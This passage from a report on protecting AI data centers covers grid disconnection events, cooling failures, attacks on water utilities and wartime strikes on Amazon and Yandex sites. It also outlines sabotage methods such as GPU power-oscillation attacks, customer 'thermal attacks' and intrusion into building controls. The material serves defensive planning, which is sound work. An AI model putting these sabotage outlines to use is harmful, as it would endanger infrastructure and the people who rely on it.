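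On-site power doesn't avoid the equipment shortage either. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks*, written after August 2026, finds that on-site and off-grid projects need many of the same scarce components as grid projects. In 2025, equipment for generating electricity, including gas turbines, was generally more vulnerable to supply problems than equipment for transmitting it. An operator that leaves the grid to avoid waiting for a transformer could therefore have to wait for a turbine. RAND studied how fast the United States can add power for AI by 2030, not how a damaged site recovers, but replacement equipment would come from the same factories.

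The best protection probably comes from combining power sources that fail for different reasons. A site with both a grid connection and gas turbines is harder to shut down than a site with only one, provided the turbines can start without grid power. But if the compressors on the gas pipeline run on the same grid as the site, one blackout could stop both supplies.

### When data centers leave the grid all at once

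Data centers can also endanger the grid, because they now draw so much power that they disturb it when they suddenly disconnect.

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. Automatic controls tried several times to switch the line back on, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds. No dip lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but about 1,500 megawatts of data center load dropped off the grid. The lost load was spread across about 60 separate connections at 25 to 30 substations, according to *Data Center Event*, a presentation for NERC (Bauer, 2025).

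The data centers' own protection systems, not the utility, had disconnected them from the grid and moved them to backup power, as their owners intended. NERC found that many of these systems count voltage dips. After a certain number, typically three within a minute, they disconnect the data center until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected at the third dip and didn't return for hours.

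When so much demand vanishes, plants briefly produce too much power, and both frequency and voltage rise. In 2024 the effects were mild. The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz instead of the normal 60 and settled within about four minutes.

A much larger event followed at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure disabled another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reports that 2,970 megawatts of load disconnected first. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group of data centers, with 1,099 megawatts, to disconnect too. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, the most it has ever lost in this way. Its operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, says the likely cause was voltage ride-through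 performance, the size of disturbance equipment can tolerate before it disconnects.

Neither event was an attack, but sabotage of a power line could cause similar dips. Dozens of data centers might then burn diesel at the same time and call the same fuel suppliers. A supplier that could reliably serve one site may be unable to deliver if it has signed the same contract with others nearby.

An operator can reduce the risk by agreeing with the utility on how large a dip the site should tolerate and how quickly it should return to the grid afterward. More tolerant settings require a UPS and cooling equipment that can handle less stable power. The operator has little reason to pay for this equipment alone, because most of the benefit goes to everyone else on the grid. Rules may solve that problem. On July 16, 2026, six days before the larger event, federal regulators ordered NERC to write the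 first enforceable standards for computing loads. PJM expects ride-through requirements in 2027.

### When the attacker is a customer

*Bit2Watt* describes a way to disturb the power supply without touching any electrical equipment. The attacker rents GPUs and runs a program that switches them rapidly between heavy computation and near idleness, so that their power draw rises and falls in a regular pattern. The program arrives over the data link as an ordinary paid job, so fences, guards and a second substation don't keep it out.

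Ji and colleagues, at Zhejiang University in China, combined laboratory measurements with simulations, and the most alarming numbers come from the simulations.

| Test | Type | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPUs, six models | Measured | Power rose and fell up to 6,000 times a second |
| About 100 GPUs in three racks | Measured | Voltage steps of more than 10 percent changed the power draw by only about 1 percent |
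| Six GPUs on an 8-kilowatt test grid, about 40 percent solar | Measured | Voltage ripple inside the UPS rose from 0.45 to 2.82 percent, above the suggested limit |
| 1,000 GPUs on a 1-megawatt local grid, 90 percent solar and similar sources | Simulated | Current distortion of 46.8 percent, and oscillations that grew |
| European transmission network | Simulated | A disturbance equal to 2 percent of the load led to the loss of about 81 percent of it |

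The test with 100 GPUs shows why fluctuations can reinforce themselves. When the voltage falls, the servers draw more current to keep their power constant, and the extra current pulls the voltage down further. Solar inverters, which connect panels to the grid, can worsen the fluctuations by amplifying disturbances at certain frequencies. On the simulated local grid, the distortion far exceeded the recommended limit of 13 percent. The damping ratio, which measures how quickly oscillations die away and is negative when they grow, fell from 0.46 with 200 GPUs to −0.27 with 1,000.

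Distorted current also heats equipment. Ji and colleagues calculate that it could trigger protective switches and shut down the servers, including those of other customers.

These results are probably a worst case. The local simulation assumed that all 1,000 GPUs changed their power in perfect unison, which Ji and colleagues admit is hard to achieve. On the test grid, the servers' power supplies absorbed much of the fastest fluctuation, although the UPS turned some of what remained into slower fluctuations that reached the grid. If the effect grows in proportion, the same effect on a 100-megawatt grid would take 100,000 GPUs of the simulated type, or fewer of today's more powerful chips. A customer that size isn't anonymous, so the attacker would probably have to steal a large customer's account.

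The simulated European blackout is the least convincing result. In July 2026, PJM suddenly lost almost 4 percent of its load, and no other customers lost power. The comparison is loose because PJM belongs to a much larger connected grid and the simulated network relied more on renewable sources. But real operators evidently have more room to respond than the simulation suggests.

The laboratory results still justify some precautions. Routine monitoring is too slow to detect the pattern, since a typical rack meter takes one reading a second. Sensors on the power lines detected it much better in tests. Ji and colleagues also recommend watching for many GPUs changing their workload at the same time. To smooth the current, they suggest installing batteries, filters and supercapacitors, which store small amounts of energy and release it very fast.

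Operators have another reason to buy equipment that smooths the current: legitimate training runs also make power demand swing sharply, because the chips work in step. Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia have already proposed handling these swings with software, smoothing features in the GPUs and energy storage in the racks. Smoothing hardware is also useful where customers want their code kept private, because it works without anyone having to decide whether a job is hostile.

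## Keeping the chips cool

Backup power doesn't help for long if the cooling has failed, because running chips keep producing heat. A rack of AI servers can overheat while its batteries are still nearly full.

### How the heat gets out

Older data centers mostly cool their servers with air. *Thermal Management in Large Data Centers* (Saridou, Bendiab and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual layout, in which air conditioners push cold air under a raised floor and into the aisles in front of the racks. The air passes through the servers and returns hot to the air conditioners, where chilled water absorbs the heat.

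One equation explains why this no longer works for the densest AI racks:

power = mass flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

Heat capacity is the energy it takes to warm one kilogram of a substance by one degree. For water it is about 4.18 kilojoules. If the water cooling a 100-kilowatt rack warms by 10 degrees Celsius on its way through, the rack needs:

100 kilowatts ÷ (4.18 × 10) ≈ 2.4 kilograms, or 2.4 liters, of water a second

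One or more garden hoses could supply that much water. Air holds far less heat than the same volume of water, so cooling the same rack with air would take more than 8 cubic meters of air a second, blowing through the whole front of the rack at about 25 kilometers an hour.

In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant flows through metal plates that sit on the chips. Pumps move the warm coolant to a heat exchanger, where it heats a second loop of water without mixing with it. The second loop carries the heat to chillers, cooling towers or dry coolers outside. Each loop needs its own pumps, and the chips overheat if either loop stops.

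Clancy and Naugle note that older data centers may need major upgrades before they can house such racks. An operator who loses a liquid-cooled hall therefore can't simply move its racks into an ordinary one.

### How long cold water lasts

A tank of chilled water can absorb heat while the chillers restart. Suppose the tank holds 20 cubic meters, and the water can warm by 10 degrees before it is too hot to use:

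- **Heat absorbed:** 20,000 kilograms × 4.18 kilojoules × 10 degrees ≈ 836,000 kilojoules
- **Time at 1 megawatt:** 836,000 kilojoules ÷ 1,000 kilowatts ≈ 836 seconds, or about 14 minutes

One megawatt is the heat from only ten of these racks. At 100 megawatts, the same tank would last about 8 seconds. Lasting 14 minutes would require a tank of 2,000 cubic meters, most of the volume of an Olympic swimming pool.

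The tank can't cool the chips if the pumps stop. If a 100-kilowatt rack and its pipes contain 50 liters of water, that water warms by 10 degrees in about 20 seconds. Operators should therefore connect the pumps and their controllers to battery power. The chillers usually draw too much electricity for batteries and have to wait for the generators.

### What operators see when cooling fails

The first sign of a cooling failure is usually a drop in water flow or a rise in temperature. Fans speed up, and chips that get too hot slow down to produce less heat. During training, one overheated chip can slow the whole run, and staff may at first suspect the software. If the temperature keeps rising, the servers shut down to save the hardware.

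Google Cloud (2026) published an unusually detailed account of a cooling failure at a data center in the Netherlands on July 15, 2026. The failure began when the grid voltage dropped for three milliseconds.

| Time after the voltage drop | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | The chiller controller went offline, and the water pumps stopped |
| 8 minutes | Storage equipment reported high temperatures |
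| 41 minutes | Network switches passed 60°C |
| 1 hour 8 minutes | Six storage clusters had shut down automatically |
| 2 hours 5 minutes | The hall reached 44°C, above the safe limit |
| 3 hours 31 minutes | Staff had shut down every machine they could still reach |
| 4 hours 41 minutes | Cooling returned to normal |
| 15 hours 10 minutes | The last affected service recovered |

The chillers had power throughout, but they shut down because no water was flowing. The failed controller had never sent the pumps a restart command. A second source of cooling was unavailable during construction work. Staff restored the flow by switching the pumps to manual control, and later put the chiller controllers on a portable battery unit.

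Faults in the backup power also cut off one row of servers, so heat didn't cause the entire outage. But it made recovery harder, because staff could remotely shut down only the machines that still responded, and a technician had to come in to restore the remote-access equipment. This hall served storage and general cloud customers. In a hall full of 100-kilowatt racks, staff would probably have had minutes to respond instead of two hours.

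Amazon had a longer outage in northern Virginia two months earlier. A rapid rise in temperature cut power in one data center and disrupted customers including the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, as Reuters reported in *Amazon cloud outage at North Virginia data center largely resolved* (2026). Servers shut down automatically when they passed their temperature limits, according to Amazon's status updates, which the monitoring service IsDown copied in *Increased Error Rate and Latency* (2026).

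The trouble began at 4:20 p.m. Pacific time on May 7. Almost 24 hours later, Amazon still expected full recovery to take several more hours, because it was adding cooling capacity gradually and restarting the racks in phases. It advised customers who couldn't wait to restart their work in another availability zone, which is one or more data centers that a cloud company runs separately so that a failure doesn't spread. That is good advice for a website, but a customer renting thousands of AI chips may not find that many free in another zone.

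### How spare cooling fails

A single event can disable several spare chillers, just as it can disable several spare power feeds. On July 19, 2022, for example, several redundant cooling systems failed at the same time in a Google data center in London, according to ITPro's *Google shut down data centre due to multiple cooling failures*. Extraordinarily hot weather had strained them all.

Cold weather contributed to a more costly failure in Aurora, Illinois, near Chicago, in November 2025. CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, runs its markets from a CyrusOne data center there. According to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), the company said that staff and contractors had overloaded the cooling system by not following the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before a frost. CME added that the first repair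 attempts made the problem worse and that several chillers eventually failed.

The site never lost power, but CME's markets were down for more than 10 hours, stopping trade in everything from gold to interest rates. CyrusOne first warned clients of a problem at 4:19 a.m. Central time on November 27, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME announced the halt more than 16 hours later, in an 8:41 p.m. email quoted by Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025).

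CME also had a backup site in the New York area but chose not to move there because its information pointed to a short outage, according to a person familiar with the matter (Insurance Journal, 2025). Amazon's estimates in Virginia were also too optimistic. An operator and its customers should therefore agree in advance on a temperature or a time at which they will move the work, so that the decision doesn't depend on a hopeful forecast.

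Safety equipment can cause a shutdown too. Slides from Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), a US government research center, describe how one battery unit's failure stopped all the chillers and water pumps. In January 2026, fire-suppressant gas escaped at the laboratory and set off an alarm meant for leaks of chiller refrigerant (Brookhaven National Laboratory, 2026). Staff had to leave the building for about two hours, several racks shut down from heat, and the last computers came back online the next afternoon.

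Nobody attacked any of these sites, but a saboteur could cause the same failures without damaging any chips, and staff might spend the first hours looking for an ordinary fault.

### Water from outside the fence

Water circulates through the cold plates and chillers in closed loops. These loops need water treatment and an occasional top-up, but they keep working if the water main runs dry. Only sites that cool by evaporation depend on their water utility from hour to hour.

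Each kilogram of water that evaporates carries away about 2.4 megajoules of heat, almost 60 times as much as a kilogram that warms by 10 degrees. A cooling plant that removed 100 megawatts of heat entirely by evaporation would still use about 3,500 cubic meters of water a day. The real figure would be higher because cooling towers also have to drain some water regularly to get rid of minerals.

Dry coolers and air-cooled chillers release heat into outside air and use almost no water, but they generally need more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially in summer. A dry cooler can't bring water below the temperature of the surrounding air, as evaporation can, so racks that need colder water also need compressors. The difference in electricity use is smaller for racks that tolerate warm water, because a dry cooler can supply 40-degree water on a 30-degree day without a compressor.

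| | Evaporative cooling | Dry cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Water use at 100 megawatts | At least 3,500 cubic meters a day | Almost none once the loops are full |
| Electricity use | Lower, above all in hot, dry weather | Higher, above all on hot days |
| If the water utility fails | Works until the site's own tanks are empty | Keeps working |
| If the grid fails | Needs less generator fuel | Needs more generator fuel |
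| Difficult conditions | Drought, and frost if staff don't prepare the towers | Heat waves |

Trucks are a poor substitute for a water main. Delivering 3,500 cubic meters a day would require a 30,000-liter tanker every 12 minutes, more than five times as often as the diesel trucks for the same site. A tank that holds a day's supply is more practical, though it would be larger than an Olympic pool.

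Many operators already avoid the problem. CyrusOne's *2026 Sustainability Report* states that 79 percent of the company's data center capacity uses only air-cooled chillers. CyrusOne presents these chillers as a way to save water, but they also remove a water supply line that an attacker could cut. Some other sites cool their halls directly with outside air, which saves electricity but can draw in soot from a nearby fire.

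Dry cooling is probably the better choice for a site that expects sabotage, because the operator can store fuel and own generators but can't own the town's waterworks. In a hot climate, a site might use dry cooling most of the year and evaporate water only on the hottest days. It would then need its stored water during a heat wave, when the utility may also be short of water.

### Attacks on water utilities

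Recent attacks show how an intruder can interrupt a water supply remotely. Utilities run their pumps and valves with programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small rugged computers that read sensors and switch machinery. In April 2026, the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and other US agencies warned that hackers linked to Iran were breaking into internet-connected PLCs (*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) confirmed disruptions at some drinking water and wastewater systems.

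According to CISA, the hackers tampered with controllers' program files and with the readings on operators' screens. Altering the readings is particularly dangerous because staff who see normal values have no reason to intervene. On July 22, CISA (2026) announced an update covering additional targeted controllers and protective measures.

A larger wave followed within days, when hackers targeted about 30 water systems in Minnesota on the night of July 26 and the next morning. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes a state memo that described the "likely desired impact" as a loss of pressure and possible contamination. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* reported CISA's finding that the hackers locked operators out and disconnected controllers by changing their network addresses, and the FBI's statement that utilities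 had experienced pressure loss and flooding. It counted attacks in at least a dozen states. The true number may be higher, because no federal rule requires utilities to report attacks.

In Clayton County, Georgia, water pressure fell and the utility, which serves 300,000 customers, told people to boil their water, but service returned within hours. In Braham, Minnesota, the well and treatment plant shut down until operators restored them. Most of the affected utilities kept running under manual control, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. US officials treated Iran as a suspect in the July attacks but had not formally blamed anyone, and they were wary that another party might be imitating Iranian methods.

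A cooling tower doesn't need drinkable water, so losing water pressure matters more to a data center than a boil-water notice. A day's stored water would have covered an interruption like Clayton County's. An operator without storage should at least ask the utility how well it can operate its system manually and whether it would supply homes and hospitals first.

### Reaching the pumps through the network

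A data center has the same kinds of controllers on site. The building management system collects temperatures, pressures and alarms, and lets staff adjust pumps, chillers and often electrical switches from one screen. Diamant (2026), in *Why AI data centres are becoming a critical infrastructure cyber risk*, says a site can have hundreds of these devices and that outside suppliers maintain many of them remotely. Diamant has a commercial interest in the problem because his employer, Claroty, sells protection for such systems, but the water attacks support his concern.

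An intruder might get into a data center's network with a password stolen from a supplier or through an infected office computer. If that network also connects to the building controls, the intruder can send commands that look like a technician's. Stopping the cooling pumps or raising a temperature limit is enough to shut down a hall.

The most important precaution is to separate the cooling controls from the office network and the internet. This is much easier than isolating the servers that answer customers' questions, because a pump needs no outside data. Operators can limit suppliers' access to periods of agreed work, with a member of staff watching. Sensors and limit switches wired directly to the equipment can protect it if the main system gives false readings. Controllers should keep the pumps running if they lose contact with the network.

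A second controller may not help if it runs the same program. In October 2026, an underground cable fault cut power to a Google data center in the London region, and two redundant controllers failed to start the generators because they detected live voltage on a feed that staff had disconnected for repairs. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the same reading led the system to block a remote attempt to switch supplies. The batteries, which last about five minutes, ran out before staff moved the site to a standby grid connection. Customers had problems for just over six hours. Google has since corrected the program and has the site's staff practice the updated emergency procedure twice per shift.

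A full water tower gives a water utility's staff time to drive to a pumping station and run the pumps by hand, but a dense AI rack overheats in less than a minute without flowing water. Manual control can therefore shorten an outage at a data center, but it will rarely keep the chips running through one. That requires pumps that restart automatically or servers that reduce their own power quickly enough.

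Separating the controls also leaves the cooling open to attack by customers, who decide how much heat the chips produce. Saridou and colleagues describe "thermal attacks", in which a customer's programs overload the shared cooling, much as those in *Bit2Watt* disturb the power supply. They cite research in which an attack on 2 percent of a data center's servers dramatically affected temperatures throughout. The attack works best where the operator has installed more servers than the site could support at full power, assuming they will never all be busy at once. It is hard to detect through monitoring because it resembles legitimate heavy work, which AI chips do most of the time. It's safer to build enough cooling for every chip at full power, or to limit each customer's power to what the cooling can handle.

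## Withstanding drones, explosives and fire

An explosion or fire can destroy a data center's chips, its cooling and a customer's only copy of their data at once, whereas an intruder who stops the cooling pumps usually leaves the chips repairable. In 2026 Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, and Ukraine attacked data centers belonging to Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine and a large cloud business. Most of what outsiders know about the damage comes from the two companies, which may have understated it to reassure customers.

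### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

The first hit was on an Amazon data center in the United Arab Emirates, at about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, 2026, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. In notices quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, Amazon reported "sparks and fire" and said that the fire department had shut off both the mains power and the generators while it fought the fire. Another UAE site also took a direct hit. In Bahrain, a drone landed near an Amazon site and damaged it. Amazon described structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from the firefighting, according to Chan's *Iran's revenge* (2026).

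The strikes badly impaired two of the three availability zones in Amazon's UAE region. The third kept working, but some of its services suffered because they depended on the other two, according to an Amazon notice copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*. Chan reports that the zones in an Amazon region all lie within 100 kilometers of each other. That spacing is enough to keep a fire or flood from disabling several zones at once, but not to stop an enemy with hundreds of drones from doing so.

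The outage affected three large Emirati banks and the ride-hailing company Careem. Amazon told customers to restore their work in other regions, ideally in Europe, but some weren't allowed to. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) points out that banks, hospitals and government agencies often have to keep their data inside the country, so they had to wait for the local sites.

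They waited much longer than Amazon first expected:

| Date | Amazon's forecast |
|---|---|
| March 1, after the first hit | Several hours to reconnect the zone |
| Soon afterward | At least a day |
| March 2 | A "prolonged" recovery |
| April 30 | Several months |
| September 15 | Some data gone for good, no date for the end of repairs |

404 Media quotes the two earliest forecasts, and Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) gives the March 2 forecast. The database company MongoDB passed the April 30 forecast on to its customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations*.

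Optimism explains only part of this, because Iran kept attacking. A drone strike hit the Bahrain region again a few weeks later, and another strike followed in early April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (2026). On July 21, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site with missiles. European satellite images reportedly confirmed the extent of the damage, according to Centrum.cz's *Cloud není připraven na válku* (2026). An operator in this position has to decide whether to start repairs while the enemy can still strike the building.

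In September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the loss is permanent. Centrum.cz reports that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what Amazon had designed its multi-zone services to withstand. Most customers had already moved by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, according to Amazon's statement in *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware).

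According to MongoDB's notice, its customers in Bahrain couldn't change their databases, move them to another region or restore them from backups. A recovery tool that runs at the same site as the data may fail when that site is damaged.

### Yandex and the strikes of October 2026

Ukraine's campaign reached more sites in less time. President Volodymyr Zelensky presented it as an answer to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers.

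| Date | Site | What was there | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Two of the company's three supercomputers | Fire, complete shutdown |
| October 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Its largest data center, designed for 63 megawatts | Several modules out of service |
| October 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | The third supercomputer | Complete shutdown |
| October 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | A data center of Russia's largest bank | Little public detail |
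| October 18 | VKontakte, Leningrad region | A data center of Russia's main social network | Services stayed up, according to the company |

Yandex had six main data centers and had run drills for losing one, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). It lost all or part of three within four days. After the first strike, Yandex told cloud customers to move their work to other zones, according to The Insider, an independent Russian outlet. By October 11, two of those other zones had also been hit. Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026) quotes the company's warning that its remaining resources were "unstable" and its advice to use any other available recovery plan.

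The effects spread well beyond Yandex. People had trouble paying in shops, ordering taxis and opening their stored photos. Several online marketplaces and supermarket chains that relied on Yandex's computers also had problems, and arbitration courts reportedly canceled or postponed hearings.

Yandex restored its key cloud services by October 23. According to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026), the company treated October 8 to November 18 as force majeure, and its usual service guarantees did not fully apply again until November 19. Customers should expect other providers to suspend their guarantees in the same way, which would make a guarantee of 99.9 percent availability of little use in a war.

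The company recovered 97.16 percent of the customer data in its cloud and said it couldn't restore the other 2.84 percent because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes, based on the company's figures for 2025. Yandex said customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing.

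Its file-storage service, Yandex Disk, did better. Yandex keeps copies of each file at different sites, so users could open a file if at least one copy was still accessible. At a company event on December 2, covered in Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026), Yandex said that it had restored access to 99.99 percent of the data on Disk and had found no file that had lost all its copies. The work still took weeks, because engineers had to reassemble racks of drives and piece together damaged fragments. The main difference between the two services seems to be that Yandex copied Disk files automatically, while cloud customers had to switch on backups themselves.

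Yandex has since switched on backups for new virtual machines in its cloud unless the customer declines, according to Prime's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ более чем к 97% данных в Yandex Cloud* (2026), and engineers are spreading the computing over new, independent sites in several regions. They opened one new zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months. The company's taxi service also prepared to work with very little computing. Its drivers can now accept an order by phone call and get the address by text message.

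On November 2, Russian President Vladimir Putin ordered commercial data centers to reserve 10 percent of their capacity for a list of services that should stay available during attacks and internet shutdowns, but this reserve only helps if the building that houses it survives.

### Conflicting accounts of the supercomputers

Yandex trained its AI models on its three supercomputers, Chervonenkis, Lyapunov and Galushkin. Chervonenkis once ranked 19th in the world. Public accounts conflict on whether the supercomputers survived. Losing them would matter more to an AI company than a few weeks of failed payments.

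| | Outside specialists, October 15 | Yandex, October 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Probably serious damage to all three | All three unharmed |
| Basis | The cooling system could have drawn soot into the racks | A brief company statement |
| Return to use | Months to clean, possibly years to replace the Nvidia chips | Once the machines are back online, with training to continue |

The sites cool their servers with outside air, according to the specialists who spoke to the science outlet T-invariant, whose article appears in full as Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026). Fans pull the air through filters and blow it across the racks, so smoke from a fire elsewhere in the building can reach servers that the flames don't. Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity, so it can cause short circuits if it settles between the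 closely spaced contacts on a circuit board. Other products of the fire corrode the metal. Yandex had begun adding liquid cooling in the summer, but the specialists doubted that it had finished.

Yandex contradicted this in the statement reported in The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026), and said it had moved the machines to safer places. Both accounts have weaknesses. The specialists were reasoning from the design of the cooling, and filters or a quick shutdown might have kept the soot out. Yandex was speaking to investors and customers in wartime, and three days later it withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

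Even by the company's account, the machines were still offline on October 26, 18 days after the first strike, and had to be dismantled, moved and set up again. A training run on them would have stopped for at least that long. It is safer for operators elsewhere to assume that the specialists were right about soot, whatever happened at Sasovo, because keeping smoke out costs far less than replacing the chips.

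### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centers

Russia destroyed a Ukrainian government backup data center with a missile in February 2022, but its attacks on commercial sites became systematic only in September 2026. On September 23, damage to providers' equipment in Kyiv disrupted the internet for about 100,000 households. The next day a strike destroyed a site that housed the hosting company MiroHost, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations*.

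On September 25, a strike damaged a data center of the telecoms company Datagroup, but all of its services continued from backup sites, the company said in Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026). Cosmonova, which carried several television channels, was hit twice, on September 25 and 26. Its staff were safe, but the data center closed and some of the channels went off the air. The strength of the buildings probably had little to do with the different outcomes.

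Anatolii Frolenkov, who represents a Ukrainian internet exchange, told The Kyiv Independent that providers can limit the damage by duplicating equipment and spreading it across several places, some abroad, but that many can't afford to.

Russia also returns to sites it has already hit. RTVI's *«Скорбная Data»* (2026) lists a Kyiv data center that moved most of its customers' services to backup sites after the first strike of the series. After reports that the damage was under control, Russia's Defense Ministry announced another strike on it. A hurried repair in the same building is therefore a poor investment.

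In late November the ministry claimed another hit, on the server rooms of MKM Telecom, according to Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine*. Overnight into December 2, drones struck a data center in Dnipro that, according to the ministry, processed satellite images for the Ukrainian army. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) had no information on the damage. These claims come from one side in a war. The ministry has described nearly every data center it attacked as military, and a commercial operator can't control how an enemy will describe its customers.

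### Distance, walls and roofs

The oldest defense against explosives is distance. Under the standard scaling rule for explosions, a charge twice as far from a wall must be eight times as large to produce the same peak pressure on it. Moving a vehicle checkpoint from 30 meters to 60 meters from the building therefore protects it more than most affordable changes to the wall. The same rule is a reason to inspect fuel trucks at the outer gate, with barriers that a heavy vehicle can't break through.

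Drones can fly over the barriers, so the roof has to provide the protection. Most data center roofs are designed to carry only snow, wind and some equipment. An operator can add a layer of reinforced concrete, preferably during the building's design, because an existing frame may not carry the weight. Another option is a net or a light screen some distance above the roof. If a small drone explodes against the screen, the blast has to cross a gap before it reaches the roof. Some Russian operators have started to put up such nets, though the nets would do very little against a cruise missile.

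The outdoor equipment is harder to protect than the chips. Chillers and dry coolers need free airflow, generators need air and an exhaust, and transformers need cooling, so operators can't simply encase them in concrete. If an attack destroys the coolers, dense racks overheat in less than a minute, even if the data hall is untouched. *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that some Russian operators began strengthening protection around their outdoor equipment before the October strikes.

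Screens and blast walls between the units can stop fragments from one explosion disabling a whole row. Splitting both the coolers and the generators between opposite sides of the building also helps, with enough spares to keep the site running after one hit. This is the same idea as 2N power feeds, but the spares must also be out of range of the same explosion.

### Containing fire, smoke and water

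A fire often does more damage than the explosion that started it. Each data hall needs its own fire compartment, separate from the diesel and the batteries. A fire compartment is a section of a building whose walls, floors and doors can hold back a fire for a set time, commonly one or two hours. The weak points are usually the openings for cables, pipes and air ducts. These openings need seals, which staff have to replace every time they run a new cable.

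Yandex lost several modules at Kaluga but others survived, as you would expect at a site with good compartments. They may also have survived by luck, or because too few drones got through to destroy them all.

Data centers need separate protection against smoke because it travels farther than flames. A hall that uses outside air should have dampers that close automatically when an outdoor detector senses smoke. Closing them also cuts off the cooling, so the servers have to reduce their power or shut down at the same time. An operator who tests the dampers but not the shutdown risks keeping soot out while letting the servers overheat. Halls with closed liquid loops are easier to seal, although most still use some air to cool the parts that the cold plates don't cover.

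Water used to fight a fire can also damage the electronics. Many halls use gas instead, but it has to stay in the room for several minutes to work. If an explosion has opened the roof, the gas escapes and firefighters will use hoses. Firefighting caused part of the damage to Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. Drains, waterproof floors between stories and a slope that leads water away from the racks can limit water damage, and they cost little in a new building.

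The fire department in the UAE was right to cut the power, since nobody should spray water around live high-voltage equipment, but this meant that the backup batteries and generators couldn't keep the data center running. Operators can install switches that disconnect one hall at a time, mark them clearly and walk the local crews through the site every year. If the firefighters trust the switches, they may leave the power on in the undamaged halls.

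### Underground and hidden sites

Several governments are considering underground data centers because concrete and rock can stop threats that nets can't. The Insider's *Минцифры подготовило рекомендации для дата-центров по защите от беспилотников* reports that Russia's digital ministry has approved guidance that sorts important data centers into three categories. The top category covers sites whose loss would interrupt state functions for an hour or more. The ministry recommends building new sites in this category underground or in bunkers, and making existing ones less visible from the air. Operators told the newspaper Kommersant that the measures would mostly work but could raise prices by up to 10 percent.

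Officials in the UAE, who have customers to win back, have also suggested underground sites. Tom's Hardware reported in September that OpenAI had been expected to take a fifth of a planned 5-gigawatt complex there but hadn't signed a lease more than a year after the announcement.

The difficulty is heat. Suppose an underground site has to remove 100 megawatts with air that warms by 10 degrees Celsius on the way through:

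- **Air needed:** 100,000 kilowatts ÷ (1.2 kilograms per cubic meter × 1.0 kilojoules × 10 degrees) ≈ 8,300 cubic meters a second
- **Size of the openings at 5 meters a second:** 8,300 ÷ 5 ≈ 1,700 square meters

That is more than six tennis courts of air intake, and the exhaust needs about the same area. A site beside a large river or the sea could instead remove the same heat with 2.4 cubic meters of water a second, which fits in a pipe tall enough for a person to stand in. Without such a source, the loops have to run up to coolers on the surface, where a drone can reach them.

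An underground site with coolers on the surface would still shut down after a strike, but its chips and data would survive. For an AI company, that may be worth the cost. Crews can replace coolers in months if they have spares, while the specialists quoted by Meduza thought replacing Yandex's chips could take years. The owner would also need spare transformers, or the surviving chips would be without power for just as long.

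Keeping a data center's location secret costs less than burying it, but protects it less. Journalists found in October that Yandex had blurred its cloud data centers on its own online maps. Nobody outside the company knows when it did this, so the blurring may have come too late to help, and it wouldn't have hidden the sites from satellites in any case. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* notes that Yandex hasn't published the location of its newest zone. Secrecy works better for smaller installations, since a few racks that hold copies of essential data could fit in almost any office building.

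### Who may stop a drone

An operator can also try to stop a drone before it arrives. Radar, cameras, microphones and radio receivers can detect it. Jammers cut the link to its pilot or disrupt its navigation, and nets, guns, lasers and interceptor drones bring it down. Jamming fails against a drone that follows a stored route without needing a signal.

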